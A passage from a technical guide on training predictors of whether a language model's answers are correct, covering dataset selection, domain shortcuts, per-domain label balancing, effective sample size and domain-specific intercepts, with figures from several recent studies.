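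A builder therefore can't simply copy a list of suitable datasets from work on another model. Hayes and colleagues' figures for seven text benchmarks show how large the differences can be. The first column pools the recent models in their main test set, and the second covers Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Recent models | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 73% | 43% |
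| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71% | 29% |
| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated) | 64% | 53% |
| BBEH (multi-step reasoning) | 46% | 3% |
| OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) | 28% | 6% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 21% | 2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17% | 14% |

The recent models answer between 20% and 80% of questions correctly on six of the seven benchmarks, but Llama does so on only three. One of those three is GPQA, where Llama's 29% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

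### What a 20–80% band achieves

Hayes and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%. They also wanted a variety of answer formats, and a variety of subjects so that the predictor wouldn't learn domain-specific shortcuts. Models made too few errors on text benchmarks, so 11 of the 20 benchmarks include images. Those 11 supplied 17,778 of the 32,419 training responses.

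The image data also improved predictions on text. Adding it to 1,000 text examples raised AUROC on text benchmarks from 0.730 to 0.789, and adding it to 2,500 raised AUROC from 0.791 to 0.815. The image data increased both the size of the training set and its share of wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The band keeps both labels reasonably common. At its edges, a dataset needs only 1.6 times as many questions as one at 50%. But it does much less about the domain shortcut, which depends on the gap between domains. For two domains of equal size with base accuracies p and q, where p is the higher, the domain-only baseline has a pooled AUROC of

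½ + (p − q) / (2(p + q)(2 − p − q))

| Base accuracies of the two domains | Baseline's pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.80 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.70 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.60 |
| 80% and 60% | 0.62 |
| 95% and 75% | 0.70 |

Datasets that the model answers correctly 80% and 20% of the time both satisfy the rule, but a predictor that only tells them apart scores 0.80, compared with 0.60 for datasets at 60% and 40%. A 20-point gap also raises this predictor's score more when both datasets are easy, as the last row shows.

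For any number of equal-sized domains, the formula becomes ½ + D / (4p̄(1 − p̄)), where p̄ is the average base accuracy and D is the average absolute difference in base accuracy between two domains drawn at random with replacement. If many domains are spread evenly from 20% to 80%, D is 0.2 and the baseline is 0.70. Narrowing the range to 40–60% lowers the baseline to about 0.57.

A predictor trained on Hayes and colleagues' mixture can still score well by recognizing a question's domain. On their test set, four of the 20 benchmarks have correct-answer rates outside the band, at 17%, 19%, 85% and 88%. Based on the size and accuracy of each benchmark, a baseline that uses only the domain would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.863 for their predictor.

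A narrower band would weaken the shortcut but exclude more datasets. It could also leave the training set without very easy or very hard domains, which matters if users will ask questions in such domains.

### What the predictor learned from this mixture

Even when the data contain a strong shortcut, a predictor may also use other information. Hayes and colleagues report an AUROC for each benchmark, from 0.557 on the image version of Humanity's Last Exam to 0.958 on LiveBench. The unweighted average is 0.793, and the average weighted by the number of correct–incorrect pairs is about 0.82. Their predictor therefore ranks answers well within most benchmarks.

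Results by difficulty support this. On the five benchmarks with accuracies between 40% and 65%, pooled AUROC was 0.909, whereas a baseline using only the domain would reach about 0.57. AUROC was 0.840 on the harder benchmarks and 0.724 on the easier ones. Hayes and colleagues link the lower AUROC on easy benchmarks to the scarcity of errors there. Subject matter could also explain it, since the easy group includes specialist chemistry and chart reading.

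Leaving benchmarks out of training gives more ambiguous evidence. AUROC on the excluded benchmarks fell by an average of 0.002 across four folds, with results ranging from a loss of 0.013 to a gain of 0.012. Hayes and colleagues conclude that no single domain is essential, but benchmarks similar to the excluded ones often stayed in the training set. The fold that excluded the image version of Humanity's Last Exam kept the text version, and every fold kept at least two mathematics benchmarks.

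Each fold's figure also pools five benchmarks, so differences between them raise it. In the fold with the highest AUROC on excluded benchmarks, 0.885, base accuracies on the main test set ran from 17% to 88%. A baseline that scored each question by its benchmark's base accuracy would have reached about 0.80. The fold with the narrowest range is more convincing, because the predictor reached 0.876 and the same baseline would have reached only 0.64. When Hayes and colleagues excluded whole domains instead, AUROC was lower than on unseen models.

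The best evidence that the predictor uses the answer is its average within-question AUROC of 0.726. This average covers the 2,389 responses to the 397 questions that had both right and wrong responses.

The name of the answering model could have helped the predictor, because stronger models are right more often. Hayes and colleagues therefore presented each answer under the names of other models, and AUROC was still 0.705. That figure appears to pool different questions, so question difficulty may contribute to it. Writing style could also still reveal which answers came from stronger models.

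None of these tests shows that the 20–80% rule made the predictor perform well, because the ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of the setup) varied the answering models, the amount of data and the inputs, but not the accuracy range.

### Weaker models as a source of errors

The builder can also find more incorrect cases by collecting other models' answers to the same questions. Hayes and colleagues trained their predictor on answers from three sets of models and measured its average AUROC on eleven models not used in training.

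| Answering models in the training set | Average AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Four strong models | 0.649 |
| The same four and GPT-5-mini | 0.778 |
| The same five, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B | 0.814 |

Most of the gain came from adding a single weaker model, GPT-5-mini. The training sets probably also grew as models were added. In the full set, the four strong models supply 19,505 responses, GPT-5-mini 4,584, and the other two 8,330. Size alone is unlikely to explain the first jump, because a separate test reached 96% of full-data performance with only 5,000 examples. However, GPT-5-mini also added a different writing style and perhaps mistakes typical of weaker models, and several of the eleven models were weaker ones. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of having more errors.

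*Generalized Correctness Models* reports a similar benefit from pooling. One predictor trained on answers from eight models had an AUROC 0.041 higher, on average, than eight predictors each trained on answers from one model. The eight predictors together had as much training data as the pooled one, so each was trained on about an eighth as many examples.

This method suits answer-level predictors that read text. A probe can't easily combine hidden states from different models, because each model has its own internal representation. A question-only predictor would be trained on conflicting labels for the same question unless its input also named the answering model.

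Pooling answers from different models can also create a shortcut. Suppose a strong model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and a weak one answers 55. Their combined accuracy is 75%, well inside the band, but the strong model still contributes only five errors. A predictor that only identifies which model wrote each answer would have an AUROC of 0.77.

### Combining easy and hard datasets

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared training sets much more systematically, though for a different purpose. Their method, Entropy Sentinel, estimates a model's accuracy on a benchmark without graded answers from that benchmark. It uses entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. A classifier turns up to 17 statistics about an answer's tokens into a probability that the answer is correct. The method then averages these probabilities over the benchmark to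 estimate the model's accuracy.

The experiment covered ten science and mathematics benchmarks and nine models with roughly 3 to 20 billion parameters. For each model, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained classifiers on every group of one to four benchmarks, 385 groups in total. They then estimated the model's accuracy on the benchmarks outside each group and calculated the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true accuracy.

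A direct comparison used two pairs of benchmarks chosen in advance. One pair combined the easy GSM8K with the hard OlympiadBench, and the other combined MATH and SciBench, which are both of middling difficulty. The easy-plus-hard pair had the lower error for all nine models, at 0.03 to 0.15 compared with 0.09 to 0.19. Correlations between estimated and true accuracy were similar for the two pairs, so the estimates from the mid-range pair mostly put the benchmarks in the right order but were further from the true accuracies.

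Training on more benchmarks also reduced the median error, which was 0.20 to 0.27 with one benchmark and 0.06 to 0.16 with four, depending on the model.

Groups of three training benchmarks had the lowest errors when their average accuracy was roughly 40% to 65%, and did worse when it was higher or lower. The best groups of two, three and four benchmarks had averages of 64%, 53% and 41%, all within the 40% to 70% range that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend, and all included GSM8K and OlympiadBench. The worst groups contained only hard benchmarks and had averages of 11% to 22%. Two well-chosen benchmarks did nearly as well as four, with median errors of 0.087 and 0.086.

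Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested global label balancing, which gives correct and incorrect cases equal total weight across the whole training group. It made almost no difference, and the median error was 0.13 with or without it. They did not test balancing within each domain. Half of their configurations also recalibrated the probabilities, which could undo much of the shift that balancing causes, so these medians may hide a larger effect in the other half. The choice of training benchmarks changed the median error by as much as 0.10 to 0.15, while the best and worst classifier settings differed by only about 0.035.

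The advantage of the easy-plus-hard pair depends on the method. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tested ATC, an older technique that sets a threshold on a single score and counts the answers that pass. When the score was the highest entropy in the answer, the median error was 0.09 for the easy-plus-hard pair and 0.08 for the mid-range pair. When the score was the summed negative log-probability of the tokens, the median errors were 0.11 and 0.07, respectively.

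Good results on benchmarks did not always carry over to ordinary conversations either. In a second experiment, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used real user requests in 11 categories and had a language model score the quality of each response. They trained on ten categories at a time and predicted the average score in the eleventh. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual scores for four of the nine models (0.79 to 0.91), but not reliably for the other five.

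These experiments cannot show which datasets best teach a predictor to distinguish individual questions. A domain-only baseline given each benchmark's base accuracy would make perfect estimates of average accuracy without ranking any two questions in a benchmark. More generally, overestimates for some answers and underestimates for others cancel out in the average.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that, across combinations of model and unseen benchmark, per-question AUROC, which measures how well a predictor ranks answers, accounted for 0.5% of the variation in estimation error with the easy-plus-hard pair and 9.7% with the mid-range pair. The easy-plus-hard pair gives better accuracy estimates but may therefore be no better at ranking answers. Its wide gap in base accuracy also strengthens the domain shortcut.

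Zhang and colleagues measured ranking directly with probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. They trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others.

| Training dataset | AUROC on GSM8K | AUROC on MATH | AUROC on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| KnowLogic (logic questions) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

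A probe trained on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, had an AUROC of 0.80 on AIME questions. Going from easy to hard mathematics reduced AUROC by 0.11, while going from MATH down to GSM8K didn't reduce it. Difficulty doesn't fully explain these results, because the probe trained on logic questions did best on AIME. The results are a reason not to train only on an easy dataset, but the experiment didn't include mixed training sets. Neither study compares the within-domain AUROC of probes trained on both easy and hard questions with that of probes trained on mid-range questions.

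### Choosing the pool

The following procedure combines these findings with the calculations above. The studies support individual steps, but none tests the procedure as a whole.

1. List the domains where the predictor will be used, and keep them whatever their base accuracy. Gather more optional datasets than the pool needs.
2. Have the model answer about 200 questions from each dataset, with the prompt, token limit and grader planned for the full run. With 200 questions, the standard error of the base accuracy is at most 3.5 percentage points.
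3. Read a sample of the rarer cases: incorrect answers in easy datasets and correct answers in hard ones. Repair the grading if necessary. Where guessing accounts for many correct answers, remove the answer options if the questions still make sense without them.
4. Replace optional datasets outside the 20–80% band. A harder or easier part of the same source is often the best replacement because it keeps the topic in the pool. If a required dataset is outside the band, collect more questions from it.
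5. Include easy and hard datasets within each topic and answer format. Otherwise, recognising "mathematics" or "multiple choice" may be enough to predict base accuracy.
6. Calculate the domain-only baseline's AUROC for several possible pools. Among pools that cover the required topics equally well, prefer the one with the lowest baseline. If even that one is near 0.8, dataset choice has left a strong shortcut, and the pool needs further balancing.
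7. If errors are still scarce and the predictor reads answers as text, add weaker models' answers to the same questions. Test the predictor on the target model's answers alone, so that recognising the answering model can't raise its score.
8. Set aside whole domains for testing before training begins, and remove their close relatives from the training pool. For example, the text and image versions of Humanity's Last Exam belong on the same side of the split.

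## Reweighting and resampling correct and incorrect answers

Choosing datasets well narrows the gaps in base accuracy, but some usually remain because the pool has to include every domain where the predictor will be used. The builder can then change how much each training case counts. Reweighting multiplies a case's loss by a number, while resampling includes the case in training more or less often. The two are equivalent on average, since a case with a weight of 2 adds as much to the loss as two copies with a weight of 1.

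### Four rules applied to the same 200 answers

In the two-domain example, the model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in A and 30 of 100 in B. The builder could apply any of four rules:

- Leave the pool as it is, so that every answer has a weight of 1.
- Give every domain the same total weight.
- Give correct and incorrect answers the same total weight over the whole pool (global label balancing).
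- Give correct and incorrect answers the same total weight inside every domain (per-domain label balancing).

The last two columns of the table count each answer by its weight.

| Rule | Weights in A (correct, incorrect) | Weights in B (correct, incorrect) | Share correct in A and B | AUROC of the domain-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool as it is | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 90%, 30% | 0.81 |
| Equal domain sizes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 90%, 30% | 0.81 |
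| Global label balancing | 0.83, 1.25 | 0.83, 1.25 | 86%, 22% | 0.81 |
| Per-domain label balancing | 0.56, 5 | 1.67, 0.71 | 50%, 50% | 0.50 |

Equalising domain sizes changes nothing here because A and B already have 100 answers each. In other pools, equalising can strengthen the shortcut. If B had 900 answers instead of 100, both answers would come from B in about three quarters of correct–incorrect pairs, and the domain-only baseline would have an AUROC of 0.62. Giving A and B equal total weight would raise that AUROC to 0.81.

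Global label balancing puts half of the total weight on correct answers, but it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in every domain. Those odds are 9 in A and 3/7 in B, so they are 21 times as high in A. The global weights multiply both by 2/3, giving 6 and 2/7, and the ratio is still 21. The gap between the domains' correct-answer rates grows slightly, from 60 percentage points to 63.5. Recognising the domain removes 31% of the cross-entropy loss after global balancing, compared with 30% before it.

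In a pool of two equal domains with base accuracies of 80% and 20%, global balancing would change nothing, because half of the answers are already correct. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that global balancing made almost no difference, although they measured errors in estimated accuracy rather than ranking.

Per-domain label balancing is the only one of the four rules that removes the link between domain and label. Its general formula is

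w(d, y) = q(d) · q(y) / p(d, y)

Here p(d, y) is the share of the pool that comes from domain d and has label y, while q(d) and q(y) are the shares the builder wants for the domain and the label. If the builder wants each domain and each label to have a share of one half, correct answers in A, which make up 45% of the pool, get a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.56. Incorrect answers in A, which make up 5%, get a weight of 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. Equalizing domain sizes uses only q(d) / p(d), and global balancing uses only q(y) / p(y). Neither weight depends on the combination of domain and label, so neither can change the odds ratio of 21.

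### What happens to the predictor's target

Let x stand for everything the predictor can see in a case, and let π be the base accuracy of domain d. Bayes' rule splits the odds of a correct answer into two factors:

P(correct | x, d) / P(incorrect | x, d) = [P(x | correct, d) / P(x | incorrect, d)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor measures how much more common such a case is among the domain's correct answers than among its incorrect ones. The second is the domain's overall odds. Per-domain balancing gives all correct answers in a domain one weight and all incorrect answers another, so it leaves the first factor alone and replaces the second with 1. In logarithms, this becomes

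balanced log-odds = original log-odds − logit(π), where logit(π) = ln(π / (1 − π))

Since logit(0.9) is 2.20 and logit(0.3) is −0.85, the log-odds fall by 2.20 for every question in A and rise by 0.85 for every question in B, so domain identity alone no longer predicts whether an answer is correct. Global balancing instead subtracts logit(0.6), or 0.41, from the log-odds of every question in both domains, which leaves the difference of 3.04 between them unchanged.

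The balanced target is therefore relative to the domain. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question in A and a 60% chance of correctly answering one in B. After balancing, the targets are 31% and 78%, because the question in A is harder than usual for its domain and the one in B is easier. A builder who needs real probabilities has to undo this shift after training.

Subtracting a constant from the score of every question in a domain does not change how the questions rank. Balancing would therefore not improve within-domain ranking if the predictor were fully flexible and had unlimited data. Any improvement must come from the limited flexibility or limited training data of real predictors.

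The probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which subtracts the average incorrect case from the average correct one, illustrates one such limit. Suppose the hidden states in each domain cluster around a centre, m_A or m_B, and correct cases differ from incorrect ones by the same vector δ in both domains. In the unweighted pool, A supplies 75% of the correct cases (90 of 120) but only 12.5% of the incorrect ones (10 of 80). The probe's direction is therefore

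δ + (0.75 − 0.125) × (m_A − m_B) = δ + 0.625 × (m_A − m_B)

The second term separates the domains. In this simple model, variation along it within a single domain is unrelated to correctness, so it only adds noise to the ranking. The term can be large, because different kinds of questions may produce very different hidden states. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a small reasoning model in two dimensions, logic questions and mathematics problems formed clearly separate groups.

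Global balancing does not change the direction of this probe, because giving all correct cases the same weight does not change their average. With per-domain balancing and equal domain weights, half of the weight on each label comes from A, so the second term disappears and only δ remains. The effect on other predictors will be less exact, but domain differences in the unweighted pool also help them predict correctness.

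The hidden states still contain information about the domain. If δ points partly from B's centre towards A's, questions in A will get higher scores on average even after balancing.

Domain can also remain useful when combined with other features. Suppose domains A and B are both balanced, and half the weight in each is on long questions. In A, 70% of long questions and 30% of short ones are answered correctly, while in B the percentages are reversed. Neither domain nor length predicts correctness alone, but a predictor that uses both can be right 70% of the time. This helps if users ask about A and B, because the predictor can distinguish between questions within each domain. For a new domain, though, the training data don't show which pattern applies.

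### The cost in data

Balancing increases the weight of the rarer label, so training depends more heavily on a few cases. Effective sample size expresses the cost as the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In a domain with n answers, per-domain balancing gives correct answers a weight of 1 / (2π) and incorrect ones a weight of 1 / (2(1 − π)), if the domain's total weight stays at n. The squared weights then add up to n / (4π(1 − π)), so

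n_eff = 4π(1 − π) × n

The builder could instead discard answers with the more common label until both labels are equally frequent, which keeps 2 × min(π, 1 − π) × n answers. For 1,000 answers, the two methods compare as follows.

| Base accuracy | Weight of a correct answer | Weight of an incorrect answer | Effective size with weighting | Answers left after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 | 5.0 | 360 | 200 |
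| 30% | 1.67 | 0.71 | 840 | 600 |
| 3.2% | 15.6 | 0.52 | 124 | 64 |

The number of answers left after discarding is always at least half the effective sample size under weighting, but it is only slightly more than half in very easy or very hard domains. These figures are approximate because the formula for effective size assumes that every case is about equally noisy.

Much of this loss of precision exists before any balancing. The same quantity, 4π(1 − π), determined how many questions an easy or hard dataset needs to match one at 50% accuracy. If a domain has only 32 correct answers, leaving them unweighted does not make the contrast between correct and incorrect answers more precise. Weighting does increase the effect of grading errors. At a base accuracy of 3.2%, each correct answer counts as much as 30 incorrect ones, and so does each wrong answer that the grader mistakenly accepts.

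Adding a domain with an extreme base accuracy can reduce the effective size of the whole pool. With 1,000 answers each from A and B, balanced within each domain, the effective size is about 1,008. If the builder adds 1,000 answers from a third domain with a base accuracy of 3.2%, balances them the same way, and gives all three domains equal total weight, the effective size falls to about 748.

The builder can avoid this by setting q(d), each domain's total weight, in proportion to the domain's own effective size (360, 840 and 124). This raises the pool's effective size to about 1,324 and still gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight within every domain. The third domain then has only 9% of the total weight. If the predictor has to work well in that domain, the builder needs to collect more of its rare correct answers.

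Domains can also be partially balanced, by using the square root of the full-balancing ratio. In A, full balancing makes an incorrect answer count nine times as much as a correct one. Partial balancing makes it count three times as much, which halves the shift in the domain's log-odds. With the same method in B, the weighted share of correct answers is 75% in A and 40% in B. If the two domains have equal total weight, the domain-only baseline has an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.81 in the original pool and 0.50 under full balancing. This is worse than full balancing, but the effective size in A is 80% of its answers instead of 36%.

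### How finely to divide the data

Per-domain balancing equalises the shares of correct answers only between the groups that the builder has defined. Suppose domain A contains two subjects with 50 questions each, and the model answers 49 correctly in one and 41 in the other. Balancing A as a whole changes their weighted shares of correct answers to 84% and 34%, which widens the gap between the subjects from 16 points to 51. The odds ratio between them stays at 10.8, as it stayed at 21 between domains under global balancing. A baseline that uses only the subject has an AUROC of 0.72 within A before and after balancing.

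Balancing by subject would fix this, but small groups make the weights unstable. In a subject with 20 questions and one error, that error gets a weight of 10. With no errors, the formula would divide by zero. One remedy is to merge similar subjects. Another is to pull each subject's estimated base accuracy towards that of its dataset:

π_subject = (c + k · π_dataset) / (n + k)

Here c is the number of correct answers among the subject's n questions, and k sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward the dataset's base accuracy. If the model answers all 20 of a subject's questions correctly and the base accuracy is 90%, k = 20 gives an estimate of 95%. This keeps the weights moderate but leaves some of the difference between subjects in the data.

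The finest grouping would balance correct and incorrect answers within each question. This would remove what a question-only predictor is supposed to learn. Suppose the model gets 20 of 30 sampled answers right on one question and 5 of 30 on another. After balancing, both questions have a success rate of 50%, as does every other question with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong would have to be excluded, although they are often the clearest examples of what it knows and doesn't know.

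An answer-level predictor can still learn from data balanced in this way, because the right and wrong answers to each question differ. However, this balancing leaves far fewer questions. Only 22 of Bulut's 128 mathematics problems would have been usable.

The best level between these extremes depends on how the predictor will be used. The history tutor cannot use the model's overall accuracy in history, but it could use the fact that the model is weaker on medieval history than on modern history. To keep that information, a builder should balance history against the other subjects without balancing the periods within it. If the differences between periods are unlikely to hold for future questions, the builder should balance by period too.

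When the pool contains answers from several models, the builder should balance each combination of model and domain separately, for the same reason as when measuring AUROC.

### Where the extra cases come from

Weighting uses every answer the builder has collected and graded, but large weights on rare cases can make training erratic. If the model is right on 3.2% of a pool, random batches of 64 contain about two correct answers on average, and 12% of them contain none. Drawing equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers for every batch avoids this without changing the average effect on training. But in a pool of 1,000 answers, the same 32 correct ones would then be drawn repeatedly, so a flexible predictor may memorise them.

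Weights can also have little effect if the predictor fits its training data perfectly. A probe on thousands of hidden-state dimensions may completely separate a few hundred training cases. Once the loss on every case is close to zero, multiplying some losses by 5 changes very little. The builder can limit this by penalising large coefficients or stopping training when the loss on separate validation questions no longer falls.

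Discarding is simpler, makes training faster, and is reasonable when data are plentiful. Discarding once permanently loses the same answers, so it is better to draw a new subset of the more common label on each pass through the data. Domains may differ in size after discarding. In the two-domain example, discarding would leave 20 answers from A and 60 from B, and discarding more to equalise the domains would leave only 40 of the original 200.

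### Sampling more answers from the model

The builder can ask the model the same questions again and keep the rarer kind of answer. The added answers have the model's own style and mistakes, so they are useful for an answer-level predictor, but they add few new questions. Suppose the model always answers 85 of A's 100 questions correctly and has a one-in-three chance of answering each of the other 15 correctly. Ten answers to each question produce about 100 errors, all from the same 15 questions.

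Repeated answers to a question are also worth less than answers to new questions. If ρ is the correlation between the labels of two answers to the same question, then r answers to each of n questions are worth roughly

n × r / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

independent answers for estimating an average. In this example ρ is about 0.63, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 150. Asking new questions of the same kind would yield about the same number of errors per answer, spread over more questions.

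For a question-only predictor, repeated sampling makes each question's estimated success rate more accurate, but it does not change the domain's base accuracy on average, so the builder still has to balance the labels. If the builder uses Kadavath and colleagues' method of one row per sampled answer, each row gets the weight for its domain and label.

Making the model's word choice more random to produce more errors could also change the kind of error. Garbled answers are easy to detect, and a predictor trained on them may miss the fluent mistakes that the model makes in normal use.

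### Filling gaps with reference or invented answers

An easier method is to add answers that the model did not write. In a domain where the model is usually wrong, the builder can add correct answers from the answer key, and where it is usually right, the builder can add wrong answers written by another language model. These additions cannot balance data for a question-only predictor, because a correct answer from the key does not show that the model knows it. An answer-level predictor can use them as a new shortcut, learning to recognize where an answer came from instead of whether it is correct.

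Suppose the builder adds 80 invented wrong answers to A, giving 90 correct and 90 incorrect answers. A predictor that recognises only the invented answers, and gives all the others the same score, would have an AUROC of 0.94 within A. If the builder also adds 40 reference answers to B, a predictor that recognises only those would have an AUROC of 0.79 within B. These additions remove the domain shortcut, but within-domain AUROC no longer shows whether the predictor can judge the model's own answers.

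In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined this problem in tests of hallucination detectors, which try to identify false statements by language models. They compared 22 detection methods on six test collections, four of which supply ready-made correct and false answers. For the other two, according to the paper, models generated the answers and people or an automated judge labelled them.

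On HaluEval, whose answer pairs came from ChatGPT, a baseline that compares the wording of answers had an AUROC of 0.98 without using hidden states. Unlike a predictor in ordinary use, the baseline has access to the reference answer, so 0.98 probably overstates how much a predictor could learn from style alone.

A second test avoids that objection. A probe on changes between layers of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.96 on the ready-made answers, but only 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the test with answers the model generated freely. The questions the model gets wrong may be harder to separate than the ready-made pairs for other reasons too, but a drop of 0.34 is large. An older probe on a single layer scored 0.54 on the ready-made answers, so not every method benefited from them.

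Both probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench, one of the collections that *PARALLAX* classes as freely generated. This suggests that probes can detect errors without ready-made answers, but the paper gives two different figures for the wording baseline on HaluBench, about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another. If the higher figure is right, wording accounts for a good part of the probes' success there too.

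A training set can have equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in every domain and still produce a poor predictor. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) trained linear probes on 800 examples each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ, all collections of short factual questions. Half of the answers in each dataset were correct, and GPT-4-turbo had written the incorrect ones. The probes did poorly at separating right from wrong answers that the tested models had produced themselves, such as the name of a politician born in New York City.

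The probes were much better at predicting retraction, where a model admits that the answer it has just given is wrong. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes measured whether the model "believed" its answer at that moment. An experiment supports this view. Shifting the hidden states in the direction of incorrect answers made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and shifting them the other way reduced retractions to almost none. A direction that captured only GPT-4-turbo's writing style would be unlikely to have this effect.

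The test questions also made the task unusually difficult. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about the facts separately, so the model made these mistakes despite having the relevant knowledge. The poor results on correctness may therefore not extend to ordinary errors, but they are still a reason not to assume that a probe trained on invented answers will work on the model's own answers.

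If the builder has to add outside answers, the same source should supply equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones in every domain. For example, another model could write one correct and one wrong answer to each selected question, in the same format. The predictor then couldn't infer the label from the source, although the wrong answers might still differ in style. The test set should contain only the target model's own answers.

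### Class weights in recent studies

Studies that report class weights have mostly used them to compensate for a scarce label within one dataset or pool, not for differences between domains. None of the three studies below trains the same correctness predictor on the same pool with and without per-domain balancing. The argument for per-domain balancing therefore rests mainly on the derivations above, and anyone building a predictor should test it on their own pool.

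Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe for every combination of six reasoning models and four datasets, so no probe could gain from recognising the dataset. The share of correct answers in the training data ranged from 21% to 84%. They multiplied the loss on each correct answer by

(number of incorrect answers / number of correct answers) × α

With α = 1, correct and incorrect answers have equal total weight. Zhang and colleagues tried eight values from 0.3 to 3.0 along with other training settings. The selected probe had α = 1 in only two of the 24 cases and a higher α in 15. The weighted share of correct answers is α / (1 + α), which can be compared with their share in the original data. These are the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

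| Dataset | Correct answers in the training data | Selected α | Weighted share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71% | 3.0 | 75% |
| MATH | 77% | 2.0 | 67% |
| AIME | 35% | 0.3 | 23% |
| KnowLogic | 44% | 0.7 | 41% |

The selected values of α largely undid the balancing. Zhang and colleagues list the original share of correct answers for 20 of the 24 cases. In 17 of them, the selected α gave more total weight to the more common label.

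This is weak evidence against balancing, because Zhang and colleagues ranked the candidate probes by accuracy on validation data with the original mix of labels. Accuracy favours a probe that predicts the more common label more often, even if another probe ranks answers equally well. The search also varied the learning rate, the size of the probe and a penalty on large coefficients, so the candidates differed in more than α. Selecting the weights by within-domain AUROC would better suit a builder who wants good ranking within domains.

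Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, used both discarding and weighting. They trained a language model to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model, the solver, and used a probe to predict whether a task would be suitable. For mathematics and coding puzzles, a task was suitable if the solver succeeded in one to three of eight attempts, so tasks that were too easy and tasks that were too hard both counted as negative. Like a question-only predictor, the probe receives the task but not the solver's answer.

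In mathematics and coding puzzles, they discarded tasks until the two labels were equally common, which left between 2,334 and 4,680 tasks for each combination of task type and solver. The software engineering tasks were bugs in real Python projects, and only 362 of the 1,757 were labeled suitable. Discarding tasks to balance these labels would have left 724, whereas weighting kept all 1,757, with an effective size of about 1,150 by the formula above.

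Wolf and colleagues tried both weighting and discarding examples for software engineering, in a search over 270 combinations of layer, averaging method, probe type and balancing method. They report results only for the selected probe, which used weighting, so the advantage of weighting over discarding is unknown. The probe's AUROC was 0.596 on projects that were not in its training data. They applied a single pair of weights to tasks from 45 projects, which leaves in place differences between projects in how often tasks were suitable. Testing on projects outside the training data at least prevents a probe from scoring higher by memorising those rates.

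The probabilities from this probe had an ECE of 0.294 before any correction, compared with 0.041 to 0.093 for the probes trained after discarding. Weighting pushes the average prediction towards 50%, but only 20.6% of the software tasks were suitable, and this gap of 29.4 points equals the ECE. For mathematics and coding puzzles, Wolf and colleagues appear to have balanced the data before setting aside the validation cases. Those probes would have had the same problem on data with the original mix of labels, so the difference in ECE does not show that weighting calibrates worse than discarding.

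In a third study, *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a fixed weight. They trained a probe to detect factual errors in individual reasoning steps, so that the system could look up evidence when an error was likely. Of the 4,348 steps used to develop the probe, 26.0% contained an error. They gave each erroneous step a weight of 3 and each correct step a weight of 1, which put 51% of the total weight on errors.

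Zhao and colleagues state that results were robust for weights from 2 to 5. Across that range, errors carry 41% to 64% of the total weight, a fairly wide band around equal weight. They give no figures and do not specify which results they checked. AUROC would probably change little, because a global class weight mostly shifts all the scores together. The number of steps flagged at a fixed threshold of 0.5 should be more sensitive, since increasing the weight from 2 to 5 raises the ideal log-odds of an error by 0.92.

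The training questions came from two medical collections, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 173 from AfriMedQA, and errors had the same weight in both. If the model makes errors more often on one collection than the other, that difference remains in the training data regardless of what that weight is.

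## Removing domain differences without discarding examples

Balancing labels within each domain puts large weights on a few rare answers. A builder can instead keep every answer's weight at 1 and change the predictor or its loss so that recognising the domain reduces the training loss less.

### A separate intercept for each domain

An ordinary linear probe adds one intercept b to the score w·h, where h is the hidden state and w holds the probe's weights. With a separate intercept for each domain d, the formula becomes

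log-odds of a correct answer = w·h + b_d

The builder fits w and the intercepts together with the usual cross-entropy loss. The intercepts can account for each domain's base accuracy, so w can fit the differences between questions in the same domain. If the hidden states didn't help predict correctness, the intercepts in the two-domain example would be 2.20 for A and −0.85 for B, the log-odds of 90% and 30%.

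Domains with few cases of one label automatically have less influence on the estimate of w. When hidden states predict correctness only weakly, each answer contributes in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is its domain's base accuracy. For the pool with base accuracies of 90%, 30% and 3.2%, this gives the same effective size as per-domain balancing with the best domain weights, but the builder doesn't have to set any.

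In a familiar domain, the builder can keep the intercept b_d to get a probability or drop it to get a ranking, since a constant doesn't change the order of questions within one domain. A new domain has no intercept, so the score w·h can still rank its questions, but the builder needs a replacement for b_d to turn the score into a probability. The builder can estimate this replacement from graded answers.

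Dropping the intercepts does not make scores comparable between domains. Suppose again that correct and incorrect cases differ by the same vector δ in every domain, and let m_d now be the midpoint between their averages in domain d. The fitted intercept is then about

b_d = logit(π_d) − w·m_d
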